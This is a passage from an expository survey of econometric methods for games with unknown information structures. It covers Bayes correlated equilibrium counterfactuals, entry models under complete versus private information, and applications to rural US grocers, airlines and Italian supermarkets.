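In the 2024 version of the paper, Miyashita shows that the observer can also calculate how uncertain players are about one another's estimates of the state, if the players' true signals are canonical. If they are not, the calculated figure can be too high or too low. The canonical signals in Game A imply a variance of 0.089 for a player's uncertainty about another's estimate, but the true variance is 0.148 in Game A, 0.052 when r = 0 and 0.014 when r = −1. An observer should therefore not rely on the canonical figure as a measure of what players know about one another.

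### Predicting play after a change in payoffs

Suppose a reform stops players' actions from affecting one another's payoffs, so that r becomes 0 while s and the players' signals stay the same. The covariance between an action and the state is then s times the fraction of the state's variance that the signals remove. Although the three games produced identical data before the reform, this covariance falls from 0.6 to 0.33 in Game A, stays at 0.6 in the second game and rises to 1.18 in the third.

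Nearly all of this difference comes from s. An observer who knew s could multiply it by the lower bound of 0.643 and predict at least 0.32 in Game A and at least 1.16 in the third game, both close to the true values. For this reform, not knowing the payoffs is a much greater problem for the observer than not knowing the signals.

The signals matter more if a reform strengthens the interaction. The next table keeps s at 0.5 and varies r, first for players with Game A's public and private signals and then for players with canonical signals.

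| New value of r | Response of actions to the state, with public and private signals | Response of actions to the state, with canonical signals |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 2.62 | 1.96 |

At r = 0.9, players with separate signals give the public signal ten times as much weight as the private one, up from twice as much before. Players with canonical signals cannot make this adjustment because they see only one number, which already combines the shared and individual errors. An observer who treated the canonical signals as the real ones would underestimate the response by a quarter.

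Miyashita therefore uses the canonical signals only to set a minimum. Let R be the fraction of the state's variance that a player's signals remove, and suppose that the state has a variance of 1 and all players have the same r, s and R. The variance of an action is then at least

- s²R if r is between 0 and 1
- s²R/(1 − r)² if r is negative

With complements, the variance is smallest when players' estimates of the state are uncorrelated, because the players then have no common movement to amplify. With substitutes, it is smallest when all players have the same information, because each can predict the others' response and so responds less.

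For Game A, the minimum is 0.25 × 0.643, or 0.16, far below the true variance of 0.56. The minimum could not equal the true variance, because the players are all estimating the same state and their estimates must be correlated. In the game with r = −1, the minimum is 0.52, much closer to 0.56. The bound is therefore more useful for substitutes, at least when players are as similar as they are here.

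### A tax on output

The variance of players' actions matters in practice because it often determines their profits. In Miyashita's main example, many small firms sell at a price of θ − A, pay a fraction t of it in tax, and spend a²/2 to produce a units. Each firm's best output is (1 − t)E[θ − A], so s is 1 − t and r is −(1 − t). Demand, θ, has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A firm's expected profit is half the variance of its output, and the expected tax revenue from each firm is t/(1 − t) times that variance.

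The tax rate that raises the most revenue depends on what the firms know. It is 60% if they have only private signals with a precision of 1, and 67% if they have only a public signal. With private signals, firms hold back less because they are less sure how much their rivals will produce.

A tax authority that has data on output and demand under the current tax can calculate each firm's squared correlation between the two. Let ρ be the average of these figures. Whatever the firms' true signals are, as long as they stay the same, a new tax rate t will give

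profit ≥ ½ · ((1 − t)/(2 − t))² · ρ

revenue ≥ t(1 − t)/(2 − t)² · ρ

Miyashita's printed bound on profit omits the factor of ½, which must be an error. With no tax and fully informed firms, each firm produces θ/2 and earns 1/8 on average, but the printed bound would guarantee 1/4.

The revenue guarantee is highest at a rate of two thirds, where it equals ρ/8. This rate does not depend on ρ, so an authority that wanted the best guarantee would need the data only to know how much revenue to expect. Setting the mean of demand to 0 may also overstate the importance of information. If mean demand is μ, revenue includes the additional term μ²t(1 − t)/(2 − t)², which does not depend on the firms' signals. When μ is large, the best rate is close to two thirds whatever signals the firms have.

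### Keeping unknown information fixed

Miyashita's method first describes the players' information and then uses that description to make a prediction. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2022), in *Counterfactuals with Latent Information*, skip the first step. They look for every prediction consistent with the data under some information structure, assuming that this structure stays the same when payoffs change. Their method applies to games with finitely many actions and states, and does not assume normality or linearity.

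To predict behavior in a new game, the observer can imagine that the players play it at the same time as the observed game, using the same signals for both. Each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in the two games. A mediator recommends one action for each game, and players must be willing to obey both recommendations after hearing both. The observer keeps only the obedient distributions that reproduce the data in the observed game, and works out what they imply for the new one. By the theorem on Bayes correlated equilibrium, this gives exactly the predictions that some fixed information structure could produce. Since every condition is linear, a computer can find the highest and lowest value of any average payoff.

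One of their examples has a single decision-maker. Suppose workers are each offered a job that is equally likely to be good or bad for them. Taking a good job gains a worker 1, taking a bad one loses 1, and refusing gives 0. The observer sees that half the workers take the job, that three quarters of the jobs taken are good, and that a quarter of the jobs refused are good. The average payoff across all workers is 0.25.

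At least two kinds of information could explain this:

- Half the workers know exactly whether the job is good. The other half know nothing and toss a coin.
- Every worker has a signal that is right three quarters of the time.

Now suppose the government pays 0.2 to anyone who takes the job. Workers who took it before will still take it, and their payoffs now contribute 0.35 to the average. The question is how many of the others will change their minds. Let g be the fraction of all workers who would switch and have good jobs, and b the fraction who would switch and have bad ones. Three conditions restrict these numbers:

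- Only 1/8 of all workers refused good jobs, so g ≤ 1/8.
- The switchers refused before, so they cannot have thought a good job more likely than a bad one. This means that g ≤ b.
- The switchers now accept, so they must expect to gain. This means that 1.2g − 0.8b ≥ 0.

The switchers add 1.2g − 0.8b to the average payoff. This amount is between 0 and 0.05, and it reaches 0.05 when g and b are both 1/8. The average payoff after the subsidy is therefore between 0.35 and 0.40. It is 0.40 under the first kind of information, in which the workers who had tossed a coin now all take the job, and 0.35 under the second, in which nobody switches.

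The observer can predict the average payoff much more accurately than the number of workers who take the job. If b is 3/16 and g is 1/8, nearly a third of workers switch, although they gain nothing on average. The fraction taking the job could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 81%.

Observers with wage data often do not know how good the refused jobs were. In that case, the range for the average payoff widens to between 0.35 and 0.45. Up to half of the refused jobs could then have been good ones, since workers with no better information would still have been willing to refuse.

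### When information may change too

A new policy may change what people know. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, point out that when a government announces a change in taxes or tariffs, media reports and studies of the policy give people additional signals. Bergemann and Morris's obedience conditions can allow for this. If workers may learn more but forget nothing, obedience in the observed game depends only on the first recommendation, while obedience in the new game depends on both the first and the second. If their information may change in any way, each game has its own conditions, and the observer can carry over only the probability that a job is good.

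| Workers' information after the subsidy | Average payoff | Fraction taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | 0.35 to 0.40 | 50% to 81% |
| At least as good as before | 0.35 to 0.60 | 29% to 81% |
| Anything | 0.20 to 0.60 | 17% to 100% |

The last row does not use the workers' earlier choices. This seems too cautious for most policies, since people who could tell good jobs from bad ones last year presumably still can. The middle row is a reasonable compromise when an announcement might be informative. Magnolfi and Roncoroni also found that fixing the firms' information substantially narrowed their predictions of supermarket entry.

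If data from after the change become available, the observer can test the assumption that workers' information stayed the same. If only 40% of workers took the subsidised job, either their information changed or another part of the model is wrong.

### Using varied payoffs to learn beliefs

With enough variation in payoffs, the observer can also recover what each worker believed. Suppose the government assigns subsidies of different sizes at random. A worker who thinks the job is good with probability p will take it with a subsidy of z if 2p − 1 + z > 0, which means p > (1 − z)/2. With a subsidy of 0.4, the cutoff is 0.3. Under the first kind of information, only the quarter of workers who know the job is bad would refuse. Under the second, half would refuse, because a bad signal leaves them only 25% confident that the job is good.

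The observer can work out the whole distribution of workers' beliefs by comparing refusals at every size of subsidy, including negative ones. Bergemann and colleagues show that this works even if the observer never sees whether a job was good. However, the size of the subsidy must be unrelated to what workers know. If the government offered larger subsidies in places where people were badly informed, the observer would mix up the beliefs of different groups.

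These beliefs are all the observer needs to predict a single decision-maker's choices in other problems that depend on the same state. In a game, the observer would also need to know what the players believed about one another.

### What firms know about their rivals

Actions sometimes reveal something about what the players knew. In Bergemann and colleagues' second example, two firms each have an entry cost of 0 or 2, and all four combinations of costs are equally likely. A firm earns 3 before costs if it enters alone and 1 if both enter. The observer sees both costs and finds that each firm enters if and only if its own cost is 0.

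The firms' decisions follow their own costs perfectly, so they must know those costs. The observer can also tell that a firm with a high cost knows nothing about its rival's cost. Such a firm would gain 1 by entering alone and lose 1 by sharing the market, and its rival enters half the time, so it is indifferent between entering and staying out. If it had any information about its rival's cost, it would sometimes think the rival more likely to stay out and would then enter, but firms with high costs never enter in the data.

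The observer learns nothing comparable about firms with low costs. They profit from entering whatever the rival does, so they would enter whether they knew the rival's cost exactly or not at all.

The observer still cannot be sure what the firms will do next, even if nothing changes. In the workers' example, the average payoff without a subsidy could only be the 0.25 already observed, because workers with the same information can always repeat their earlier choices and cannot do better. In the entry game, the two firms' total profit averages 2 in the data. But another equilibrium exists with the same costs and information, in which firm 1 always enters and firm 2 enters only if its cost is low. Firm 1 is willing to enter when its cost is high because it is indifferent between entering and staying out, and firm 2 then prefers to stay out when its own cost is high. Total profit in this equilibrium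 averages only 1.5, because firm 1 sometimes pays a high cost to enter a market that firm 2 would have served more cheaply.

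## What follows from assuming that rival firms know each other's profits?

The observer in the last example could see both firms' costs. Economists who study entry usually see only which firms operate in each market and a few facts about that market, and most have assumed either complete or private information. The same data can rule out competition if information is assumed to be complete, but be consistent with strong competition if it is assumed to be private.

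### One game, two solutions

Two firms each decide whether to enter a market, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Firm i earns β + εᵢ if it enters alone and β + εᵢ − Δ if its rival enters too. β is the average profit of a lone firm in markets of this kind, Δ is the profit a firm loses when its rival also enters, and εᵢ is firm i's payoff shock.

Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss assumed in work from around 1990 that both firms know both shocks, as did Steven Berry in a 1992 study of airlines. Under this assumption, a firm whose shock is below −β stays out whatever its rival does, and a firm whose shock is at least Δ − β always enters. A firm in between enters only if its rival stays out. If both firms are in between, the market has room for only one, and either could be the entrant in equilibrium.

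Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls such a model incomplete because for some shocks it does not predict a single outcome. As Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, the model does not specify how often each firm gets the markets with room for only one, so an observer can divide those markets between the firms in different ways and fit the same data with different payoffs. Bresnahan and Reiss avoided the problem by predicting only the number of entrants, which is one in either equilibrium, but they had to treat the two firms as identical.

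The other approach assumes that each firm knows only its own shock. Grieco credits Katja Seim with introducing it to empirical work in 2006. A firm enters if β + εᵢ is at least Δp, where p is the probability that its rival enters. If firms know no more about their rivals than the observer does, the observer can estimate p from how often firms enter similar markets, then analyse each firm as if it were deciding alone. Bajari, Hong, Krainer and Nekipelov used this method in 2010.

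For a numerical example, let the shocks be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. With private shocks, a firm enters if its shock is at least Δp − β, which has probability (1 + β − Δp)/2. In equilibrium this must equal p, so

p = (1 + β)/(2 + Δ)

If β = 0 and Δ = 0.5, each firm enters with probability 0.4. The table compares outcomes in the two versions of the game.

| | Both enter | Exactly one enters | Neither enters |
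|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm knows only its own shock | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| Both firms know both shocks | 6.25% | 68.75% | 25% |

Firms with private shocks make two kinds of mistake. In 11% of markets, both stay out although at least one of them could have made a profit alone. In nearly 10%, both enter and at least one loses money. Neither happens when the firms know both shocks, provided they do not randomise.

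### Mistaking private shocks for shared knowledge

Suppose an observer has data from the first row of the table but assumes that firms know both shocks and that the shocks are independent. Under these assumptions, both firms stay out only if both shocks are below −β, which has probability ((1 − β)/2)², or 0.36 if β = −0.2. Both enter only if both shocks are at least Δ − β, which has probability ((1 + β − Δ)/2)², or 0.16 with the same β if Δ = 0. The observer therefore concludes that the firms do not compete.

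These values fit the data perfectly, because if Δ were 0, each firm would enter with probability 0.4 regardless of what the other did. When firms know each other's shocks, competition makes one firm stay out of markets that the other enters, so their decisions are negatively correlated. This observer sees no correlation and infers that there is no competition. When shocks are private, a firm cannot react to its rival's actual decision, so competition makes both firms less likely to enter any market. The observer attributes this to the markets being unprofitable.

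If a regulator barred firm 2 from these markets, firm 1 would enter 50% of them instead of 40%, and its average profit would rise from 0.16 to 0.25. Because of this mistake, the observer would predict no change in firm 1's entry rate or average profit.

The conclusion that Δ = 0 also depends on the usual assumption that firms do not randomise. If they can, β = 1 and Δ = 2.5 also fit the data. With these values, every market has room for exactly one firm, and in one equilibrium each firm enters with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between entering and staying out. That probability averages 0.4, and the two decisions are independent. Such randomising is plausible. *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) studied contractors deciding whether to bid on highway projects in California, and found that an equilibrium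 was more likely to occur if it involved randomising.

An observer with outside knowledge of profits can detect the error. Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, use the same numbers but treat β = 0 as known. If firms know both shocks, firm 1 should then be the only entrant in at least 25% of markets, for any Δ between 0 and 1. With private shocks it is the only entrant in 24%, so the observer can tell that something is wrong. If the firms lost different amounts to competition, say 0.2 and 0.8, the frequency of this outcome might not reveal the error.

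An observer who correctly assumes private shocks makes no false inference but learns less. The data contain one useful number, p = 0.4, and the equilibrium condition turns it into

β = 0.4Δ − 0.2

So β could be −0.2 with no competition, 0 with Δ = 0.5, or 0.2 with Δ = 1. Firms may be entering rarely either because the markets are poor or because they expect competition to reduce their profits.

The opposite mistake, assuming that shocks are private when firms know each other's profits, is easier to detect. In the second row of the table, if a coin toss decides who enters when there is room for only one firm, each firm enters about 41% of markets. If their decisions were independent, both would enter 16.5% of markets, but both enter only 6.25%. Whatever rule replaces the coin toss, the decisions remain negatively correlated as long as Δ is above 0 and the shocks sometimes settle a firm's decision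 regardless of its rival. Independent private shocks cannot produce this correlation when the game has only one equilibrium, as it does here for any Δ below 2. To keep assuming private shocks, an observer would have to suppose that the shocks are correlated or that firms switch between equilibria.

### A cost that only one firm pays

To separate β from Δ, the observer with private shocks needs a variable that affects one firm's profit alone. Lewbel and Tang (2012) suggest the recorded part of a firm's fixed costs. Suppose that in some markets firm 1 has to pay an extra 0.3 to enter, and that both firms and the observer know where. The entry probabilities in those markets satisfy

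p₁ = (1 + β − 0.3 − Δp₂)/2 and p₂ = (1 + β − Δp₁)/2

With β = 0 and Δ = 0.5, firm 1's entry rate falls from 0.40 to 0.24 and firm 2's rises from 0.40 to 0.44. In the second equation, the rise in firm 2's rate is Δ/2 times the fall in firm 1's. The rise of 0.04 is a quarter of the fall of 0.16, so Δ must be 0.5, and the earlier equation then gives β = 0.

An observer who assumed there was no competition would also discover the mistake from this variable. If Δ were 0, a cost that falls on firm 1 would not affect firm 2.

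In these data, firm 2 enters 44% of the markets with the extra cost, whether or not firm 1 enters. This is the sign of private information that Grieco proposes to look for, but the contrast with complete information is less sharp than his description suggests. When firms know both shocks, firm 1's decision depends partly on firm 2's shock, so firm 1's cost can still help an observer predict firm 2's choice, even after accounting for what firm 1 did. A simple comparison is therefore not enough, and Grieco estimates a full model.

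If the cost varies enough, the observer can recover the payoffs without knowing what the firms knew. Where firm 1 is certain to stay out, firm 2 enters with probability (1 + β)/2, or 0.5. Where firm 1 is certain to enter, firm 2 enters with probability (1 + β − Δ)/2, or 0.25. The difference is Δ/2 under either assumption about information, because firm 2 already knows what firm 1 will do. Grieco proves that this works in his more general model, and Bajari and colleagues use the same idea for games of complete information. However, few real datasets contain such extreme markets, and because firm 2 behaves the same way in them under either assumption, the observer can't use them to learn what the firms knew.

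### A model with both kinds of shock

Grieco allows for both assumptions by splitting each firm's shock into a public part uᵢ, which both firms see, and a private part νᵢ, which only firm i sees. Both parts are normally distributed. The public parts may be correlated between firms, while the private parts are independent. Together they have a variance of 1, and Grieco estimates the share of it that is public. A share of 1 gives the complete-information game, and a share of 0 gives the game with private shocks.

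After seeing u₁ and u₂, each firm enters if its private shock is above some cutoff. The cutoff depends on how likely the rival is to enter, which depends on the rival's cutoff, so an equilibrium is a pair of cutoffs that are best responses to each other. There can be up to three such pairs.

Private information tends to reduce the number of equilibria. With β = 0.5, Δ = 1 and almost no private uncertainty, for example, there are several equilibria whenever both public shocks lie between −0.5 and 0.5. As private uncertainty grows, this region shrinks and eventually disappears, because each firm's decision depends more on its own private shock and less on what it expects its rival to do. Multiple equilibria persist longest where the two firms look about equally strong, so that neither is the obvious entrant.

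Grieco makes no assumption about which equilibrium firms play. The choice may vary between markets and depend on anything both firms can see, but not on their private shocks. For each set of parameter values, Grieco computes the equilibria for many draws of the public shocks, then searches for the way of choosing among them that makes the data most likely. If the fit is still significantly worse than that of the best alternative, Grieco rejects those parameter values. The result is the range of values not rejected, rather than a single estimate.

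With this flexibility, two firms' decisions may be correlated because of what they both know or because of how they settle on an equilibrium, and Grieco could not show that the data separate the two. He did show that each extreme is testable. For instance, if the firms know everything and do not randomise, both enter only when each would enter whatever the other did. How they choose among equilibria then does not affect the number of markets with two firms, and the observer can check that number in each kind of market.

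### Wal-Mart and the village grocer

Grieco applies the model to 4,803 rural postal areas in the United States. Each had fewer than 15,000 people, never more than two grocery stores open at once between 1994 and 2006, and no other grocery within five miles. In 2002, 62% had one store, 15% had two and 23% had none. Supercenters, the very large stores where Wal-Mart and others sell both groceries and general merchandise, were spreading quickly, and the median distance from these areas to the nearest one fell from 31 miles in 1998 to 21 in 2002. Many people feared that supercenters would drive small grocers out of business and leave rural areas without a local shop.

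The model treats each grocer's decision to operate in 2002 as a single choice. Profits depend on the area's population, whether there is a supercenter within 20 miles, and whether a second grocer operates. The variable that affects only one firm's profit is whether that firm was already open in 1998, since a new firm has to pay to set up a store.

This works only if the shocks are unrelated to which stores were open in 1998. Grieco acknowledges that this condition fails if public shocks persist. They probably do, since a store with the best site in town in 2002 is likely to have had it in 1998. The estimated cost of opening a store may therefore partly reflect lasting advantages of the stores that were already there.

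The estimates rule out purely private shocks. The public share of the variance is between 0.45 and 1, with 95% confidence, so the shocks could be entirely public, or more than half of their variance could be private. The estimated effect of competition depends on what firms are assumed to know. In the smallest areas with no supercenter nearby, a second grocer lowers profit by an estimated 0.57 standard deviations of the shock if firms know each other's shocks, and by 0.85 if shocks are private. The flexible model, which allows both public and private shocks, gives a range of 0.15 to 1.60.

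In *Estimation of Discrete Games with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2020), Magnolfi and Roncoroni found for Italian supermarkets that assuming complete information ruled out strong competitive effects that weaker assumptions allowed.

An observer who tested only the two extremes would have rejected private shocks, kept the assumption of complete information and made predictions from it. The table shows the consequences for areas with 3,000 to 6,000 people. The figures are 95% confidence intervals for the change in a grocery store's value, which is its expected profit before the shocks are known.

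| Event | Complete information | Grieco's flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| A supercenter opens near a lone grocer | −10% to +2% | −16% to +8% |
| A supercenter opens near one of two grocers | −11% to −3% | −22% to +1% |
| A second grocer opens, with no supercenter nearby | −25% to −21% | −58% to −4% |

The complete-information model leads to its most overconfident conclusions about local competition. In this model, firms know what their rival will do, so they never open a store that loses money, and a rival can at most reduce their profit to zero. If firms are unsure about each other, both may open in a market that can support only one, and a new rival can reduce a grocer's expected profit by more than half.

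The same uncertainty explains why a supercenter might help a lone grocer. The supercenter makes the area less attractive to a second local store, which reduces the risk that both grocers will open and lose money. Assuming complete information rules out this risk, and therefore most of the possible benefit to the grocer.

Grieco also asks whether a lone grocer would rather face a supercenter or a second local store. Under complete information, the grocer prefers the supercenter, by between 6% and 26% of the store's value across all sizes of market. The flexible model gives a range of −5% to 45%, which mostly favors the supercenter but does not rule out a preference for the second local store.

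The complete-information predictions may still be correct. They all lie within the flexible model's ranges, and the true values may too. But their precision comes from an assumption that the data do not support over its alternatives. The flexible ranges also involve some judgement, because Grieco uses a cutoff he describes as ad hoc to exclude ways of choosing equilibria that fit the data badly. He reports that changing the cutoff makes little difference.

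The information assumption has less effect on predictions about the number of stores, and the two models broadly agree on these. Grieco predicts that between 26% and 52% of the smallest areas will have no grocer in the long run without a supercenter nearby, and between 30% and 62% with one. Population size matters much more than the supercenter. A planner worried about access to food could therefore have used the simpler model, but it could have badly misled a grocer deciding what a store was worth.

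### Testing what firms know

*A Semiparametric Test of Agent's Information Sets for Games of Incomplete Information* (Navarro and Takahashi, 2012) tests an assumption about firms' information without estimating their payoffs. If firms' shocks are private and independent, their entry decisions are also independent once the observer has accounted for everything that the firms and the observer both know. The test therefore predicts one firm's entry from a flexible function of the recorded covariates, then adds the rival's entry to the predictors. If that improves the prediction, the test rejects independent private shocks. In simulations where the rival could see part of each shock, a part that made up a quarter of the shock's variance, the test rejected about 80% of the time with 200 markets and almost always with 450.

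Shocks may also be private but correlated, in which case a firm can infer something about its rival's shock from its own. Navarro and Takahashi's second test therefore checks whether the rival's shock helps predict a firm's decision after accounting for the firm's own shock. The observer sees neither shock, so the test requires an assumption about the form of their joint distribution. It is also less powerful than the first test, detecting the problem 54% of the time with 250 markets and the same degree of visibility.

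They applied both tests to five large US airlines on 1,212 routes in early 2006, and both decisively rejected the hypothesis that shocks are private. The test statistic was 23.2 in the first test, against a critical value of 13.3, and 181 in the second, against 37.6. They conclude that airlines know at least some of the factors that affect one another's profits but are not in the data.

That conclusion seems right, but it may be more about demand than about rivals. The data describe each route by the populations of the two cities, the distance between them and the airlines' networks. Orlando attracts far more visitors than most cities of its size, and every airline knows this. Airlines could fail the first test for that reason alone, even if none knew anything about another's costs. The second test allows for correlated shocks but assumes the same correlation between every pair of airlines,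 so it may reject private shocks just because some pairs are more alike than others.

Navarro and Takahashi also assume that public information recorded in the data determines which equilibrium firms play. De Paula and Tang instead assume that shocks are private and independent, and treat the same kind of dependence between decisions as evidence of several equilibria.

Passing the first test does not prove that the shocks are private either, since firms that know each other's shocks but do not compete would also pass it.

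Han and colleagues test whether firms know at least a specified amount. For each set of payoffs, they compute every pattern of entry that could arise in a Bayes correlated equilibrium if firms had at least that information. If no payoffs can produce the observed pattern, they reject the assumption. The test can show that firms know less than the specified amount, but not that they know more. Navarro and Takahashi instead test whether firms know more than the standard model allows.

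To find out whether an airline with a hub at one end of a route knows more than its competitors, one study tests the assumption that the hub airline knows everyone's shocks and each of the others knows at least its own. It divides 1,810 routes from early 2019 into 16 types by characteristics such as size and the hub airline's presence. It rejects the assumption for two types with a strict correction for running many tests, and for seven with a less strict one. All the rejections are for routes that are large or where the hub airline has a strong presence.

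Han and colleagues read this as strong evidence that hub airlines lack such an advantage. The evidence is strong for those routes if the model of profits is right, but in at least nine of the 16 types the data are compatible with a fully informed hub airline. The finding is also consistent with Navarro and Takahashi's, since an airline may know a lot about its rivals' prospects without knowing everything.

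## What can be estimated when the signals are left open?

Grieco's model still requires each firm's shock to split into a public part and a private part. Magnolfi and Roncoroni drop this restriction and assume only that each firm knows its own payoff, the recorded covariates and the distribution of its rivals' shocks. Firms may also receive any other signals, public or private, and these may differ from one market to the next. One firm may know far more about its rival than the rival knows about it.

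Because Bayes correlated equilibrium covers every outcome that the unspecified signals could produce, the observer can check, for each candidate set of payoffs, whether some Bayes correlated equilibrium would reproduce the observed frequency of each outcome. The candidates that pass make up the identified set.

### Checking one candidate

In the two-firm entry game, firm i earns β + εᵢ if it enters alone and β + εᵢ − Δ if its rival also enters. Magnolfi and Roncoroni replace the continuous shocks with a grid of values so that a computer can handle them. Let f(ε₁, ε₂) be the probability of each pair of shocks, and P(a₁, a₂) the observed frequency of each pair of actions, where 1 means entering and 0 means staying out. The unknowns are the nonnegative probabilities ψ(a₁, a₂, ε₁, ε₂) of each combination of actions and shocks.

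Consistency with the prior requires that, for every pair of shocks,

ψ(0, 0, ε₁, ε₂) + ψ(0, 1, ε₁, ε₂) + ψ(1, 0, ε₁, ε₂) + ψ(1, 1, ε₁, ε₂) = f(ε₁, ε₂)

Obedience requires that firm 1, whatever its shock, is willing to enter when the mediator recommends it and to stay out when the mediator recommends that. For every ε₁,

Σ [ψ(1, 0, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁) + ψ(1, 1, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁ − Δ)] ≥ 0

Σ [ψ(0, 0, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁) + ψ(0, 1, ε₁, ε₂)(β + ε₁ − Δ)] ≤ 0

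where both sums are over firm 2's possible shocks. Firm 2 has the same two conditions. Finally, the equilibrium must fit the data, so for every pair of actions the sum of ψ(a₁, a₂, ε₁, ε₂) over all shocks must equal P(a₁, a₂).

With 50 possible values for each shock, there are 10,000 unknowns, 2,500 consistency conditions, 200 obedience conditions and four frequencies to match. Once the observer has fixed β, Δ and f, every condition is linear in ψ, so the observer can use linear programming to check whether a solution exists. Magnolfi and Roncoroni calculate how far the observed frequencies are from the nearest ones that a Bayes correlated equilibrium could produce, and the candidate passes if this distance is zero. Finding the distance is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

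When the payoffs are unknown too, the problem is no longer convex, because β and Δ multiply ψ in the obedience conditions. The observer therefore has to try many candidates separately.

A very coarse grid shows how the check works. Suppose β is known to be 0, and each firm's shock is equally likely to be 1 or −1, independently of the other's. In the data, both firms enter 12.5% of markets, each firm enters alone in 31.25%, and neither enters the remaining 25%.

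A firm with a low shock always stays out. Both firms have low shocks in 25% of markets, which accounts for all the markets without an entrant, so at least one firm must enter whenever either has a high shock. So when both have high shocks, both enter half the time, and each enters alone a quarter of the time.

The obedience conditions then restrict Δ. When a firm with a high shock enters, its rival also enters with probability 0.125/0.4375, or 2/7. The firm's expected payoff from entering, 1 − 2Δ/7, cannot be negative, so Δ is at most 3.5. A firm with a high shock stays out only when its rival enters, so its payoff from entering, 1 − Δ, cannot be positive and Δ is at least 1. The identified set runs from 1 to 3.5.

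For example, Δ could be 3 if, in half of the markets where both shocks are high, one firm chosen at random learns the other's shock and stays out. A firm with a high shock that doesn't learn the other's shock enters, expecting to earn 1 − 6/7. In the markets where both shocks are high and neither firm learns the other's, both enter and each lose 2.

An observer who assumed complete information would conclude that Δ is exactly 1, because otherwise firms with high shocks would either always enter together or never do so. Randomising would not allow another value of Δ, since it would leave some of these markets empty. An observer who assumed that firms know only their own shocks would find that no value of Δ fits, because firms with high shocks would always have to enter, and both firms would then enter 25% of markets.

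Magnolfi and Roncoroni prove that their identified set is sharp, meaning that it contains no value that the observer could rule out with the same data and assumptions. By Bergemann and Morris's theorem, a value is in the set exactly when some signals could produce the data with that value. This holds even if different markets are in different equilibria.

### How wide is the range?

Magnolfi and Roncoroni apply the method to the game with uniform shocks between −1 and 1, again taking β = 0 as known. The true value of Δ is 0.5, and they consider values up to 1. If the data come from firms that know only their own shocks, the identified set runs from 0.33 to 1. An observer who assumed complete information and looked only at how often both firms enter would estimate Δ at 0.2, which is outside the set. For a given Δ, joint entry is rarer under complete information than under any other assumption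 about what the firms know, so this observer would infer weak competition to explain how often both firms enter.

The upper end of 1 is only the largest value they tried, but the data also limit Δ. Each firm enters 40% of markets, so an entrant's average shock is at most 0.6, and an entrant meets its rival 40% of the time. If entering is worthwhile on average, 0.6 − 0.4Δ cannot be negative, so Δ is at most 1.5.

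If the data come from firms that know both shocks, the computed range for Δ is 0.47 to 1. A firm whose shock exceeds Δ always enters, so both firms enter at least ((1 − Δ)/2)² of markets. In these data both enter only 6.25% of markets, so the exact lower end must be 0.5. The computed one is slightly lower because the calculation uses a grid and accepts candidates that narrowly fail.

Covariates narrow the range greatly. In a simulation with normally distributed shocks, each firm's profit also depends on a common covariate and a covariate specific to that firm. The true value of Δ is 1, and a firm's own covariate shifts its profit by either one or three standard deviations of the shock. The table gives the range for the loss that firm 1's entry causes firm 2.

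| What the firms actually know | Own covariate is −1, 0 or 1 | Own covariate is −3, 0 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both know both shocks | 0.82 to 2.19 | 0.88 to 1.06 |
| Each knows only its own shock | 0.79 to 1.65 | 0.88 to 1.06 |
| One knows both, the other only its own | 0.72 to 2.04 | 0.88 to 1.06 |

With the larger shifts, firm 1's decision is almost certain in some markets, so the range hardly depends on what the firms know. Magnolfi and Roncoroni prove that if such covariates can take arbitrarily extreme values, β and Δ are point identified, as in Grieco's model.

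They have no such result for the correlation between the firms' shocks. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.8 and the smaller shifts, the identified set for the correlation runs from 0.12 to 0.8, because correlated signals can make firms act alike even if their profits are not closely related.

The observer would lose more information by weakening the assumption of equilibrium. Magnolfi and Roncoroni also consider assuming only that firms avoid actions that no belief about their rival could justify. In their example, the data then put no upper limit on how much competition lowers a firm's payoff.

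### Italian supermarkets and large malls

Magnolfi and Roncoroni use the method to study whether large shopping malls drive out local supermarkets in Italy. Critics feared that the malls' grocery stores would leave people without a supermarket nearby. Others expected malls to attract shoppers and bring business to local stores.

The data in the 2020 working paper cover 484 local grocery markets in northern and central Italy at the end of 2013, excluding large cities. Of these markets, 63 had a mall with at least 50 shops, including a grocery store. In a simple regression that adjusts for market size and region, markets with a mall have 0.44 fewer supermarkets, but the standard error is 0.28, so the estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

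The model has three players: consumer and retailer cooperatives, independent Italian chains, and the French chains Auchan and Carrefour. Each decides whether to have at least one store of 1,500 square metres or more in a market. Profits depend on market size, the presence of a mall, whether the market is in the group's home region, and which other groups enter. The home-region variable is the one that affects only one group's profit.

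Magnolfi and Roncoroni treat the location of malls as given. They argue that malls draw customers from a much wider area than supermarkets do, and that developers have to build where they can find land and get permission. The estimates would still be misleading if developers favoured places that were attractive to supermarkets for reasons missing from the data.

The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the effects on profit, in standard deviations of the shock.

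| Effect on profit | Firms know at least their own shocks | Complete information | Private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of a cooperative on its rivals | −5.30 to −1.11 | −2.40 to −0.73 | −0.55 to 0.47 |
| Of an Italian chain on its rivals | −6.11 to −1.69 | −2.45 to −1.34 | −1.08 to −0.29 |
| Of a French chain on its rivals | −7.12 to −1.55 | −3.46 to −0.39 | 1.73 to 3.51 |
| Of a mall on cooperatives | −3.26 to 1.79 | −2.37 to 0.45 | −2.03 to −1.19 |
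| Of a mall on Italian chains | −3.77 to 1.49 | −2.63 to −0.53 | −1.46 to −0.42 |
| Of a mall on French chains | −2.94 to 1.02 | −4.39 to −0.19 | −1.30 to −0.46 |

With weak assumptions about information, the observer can be confident that every group's presence hurts its rivals, but cannot tell whether malls hurt any of them. An observer who assumed complete information would conclude that malls hurt both the Italian and the French chains. That assumption would also rule out the strongest effects of competition between supermarkets because, as with Grieco's grocers, it does not allow firms to enter a market by mistake.

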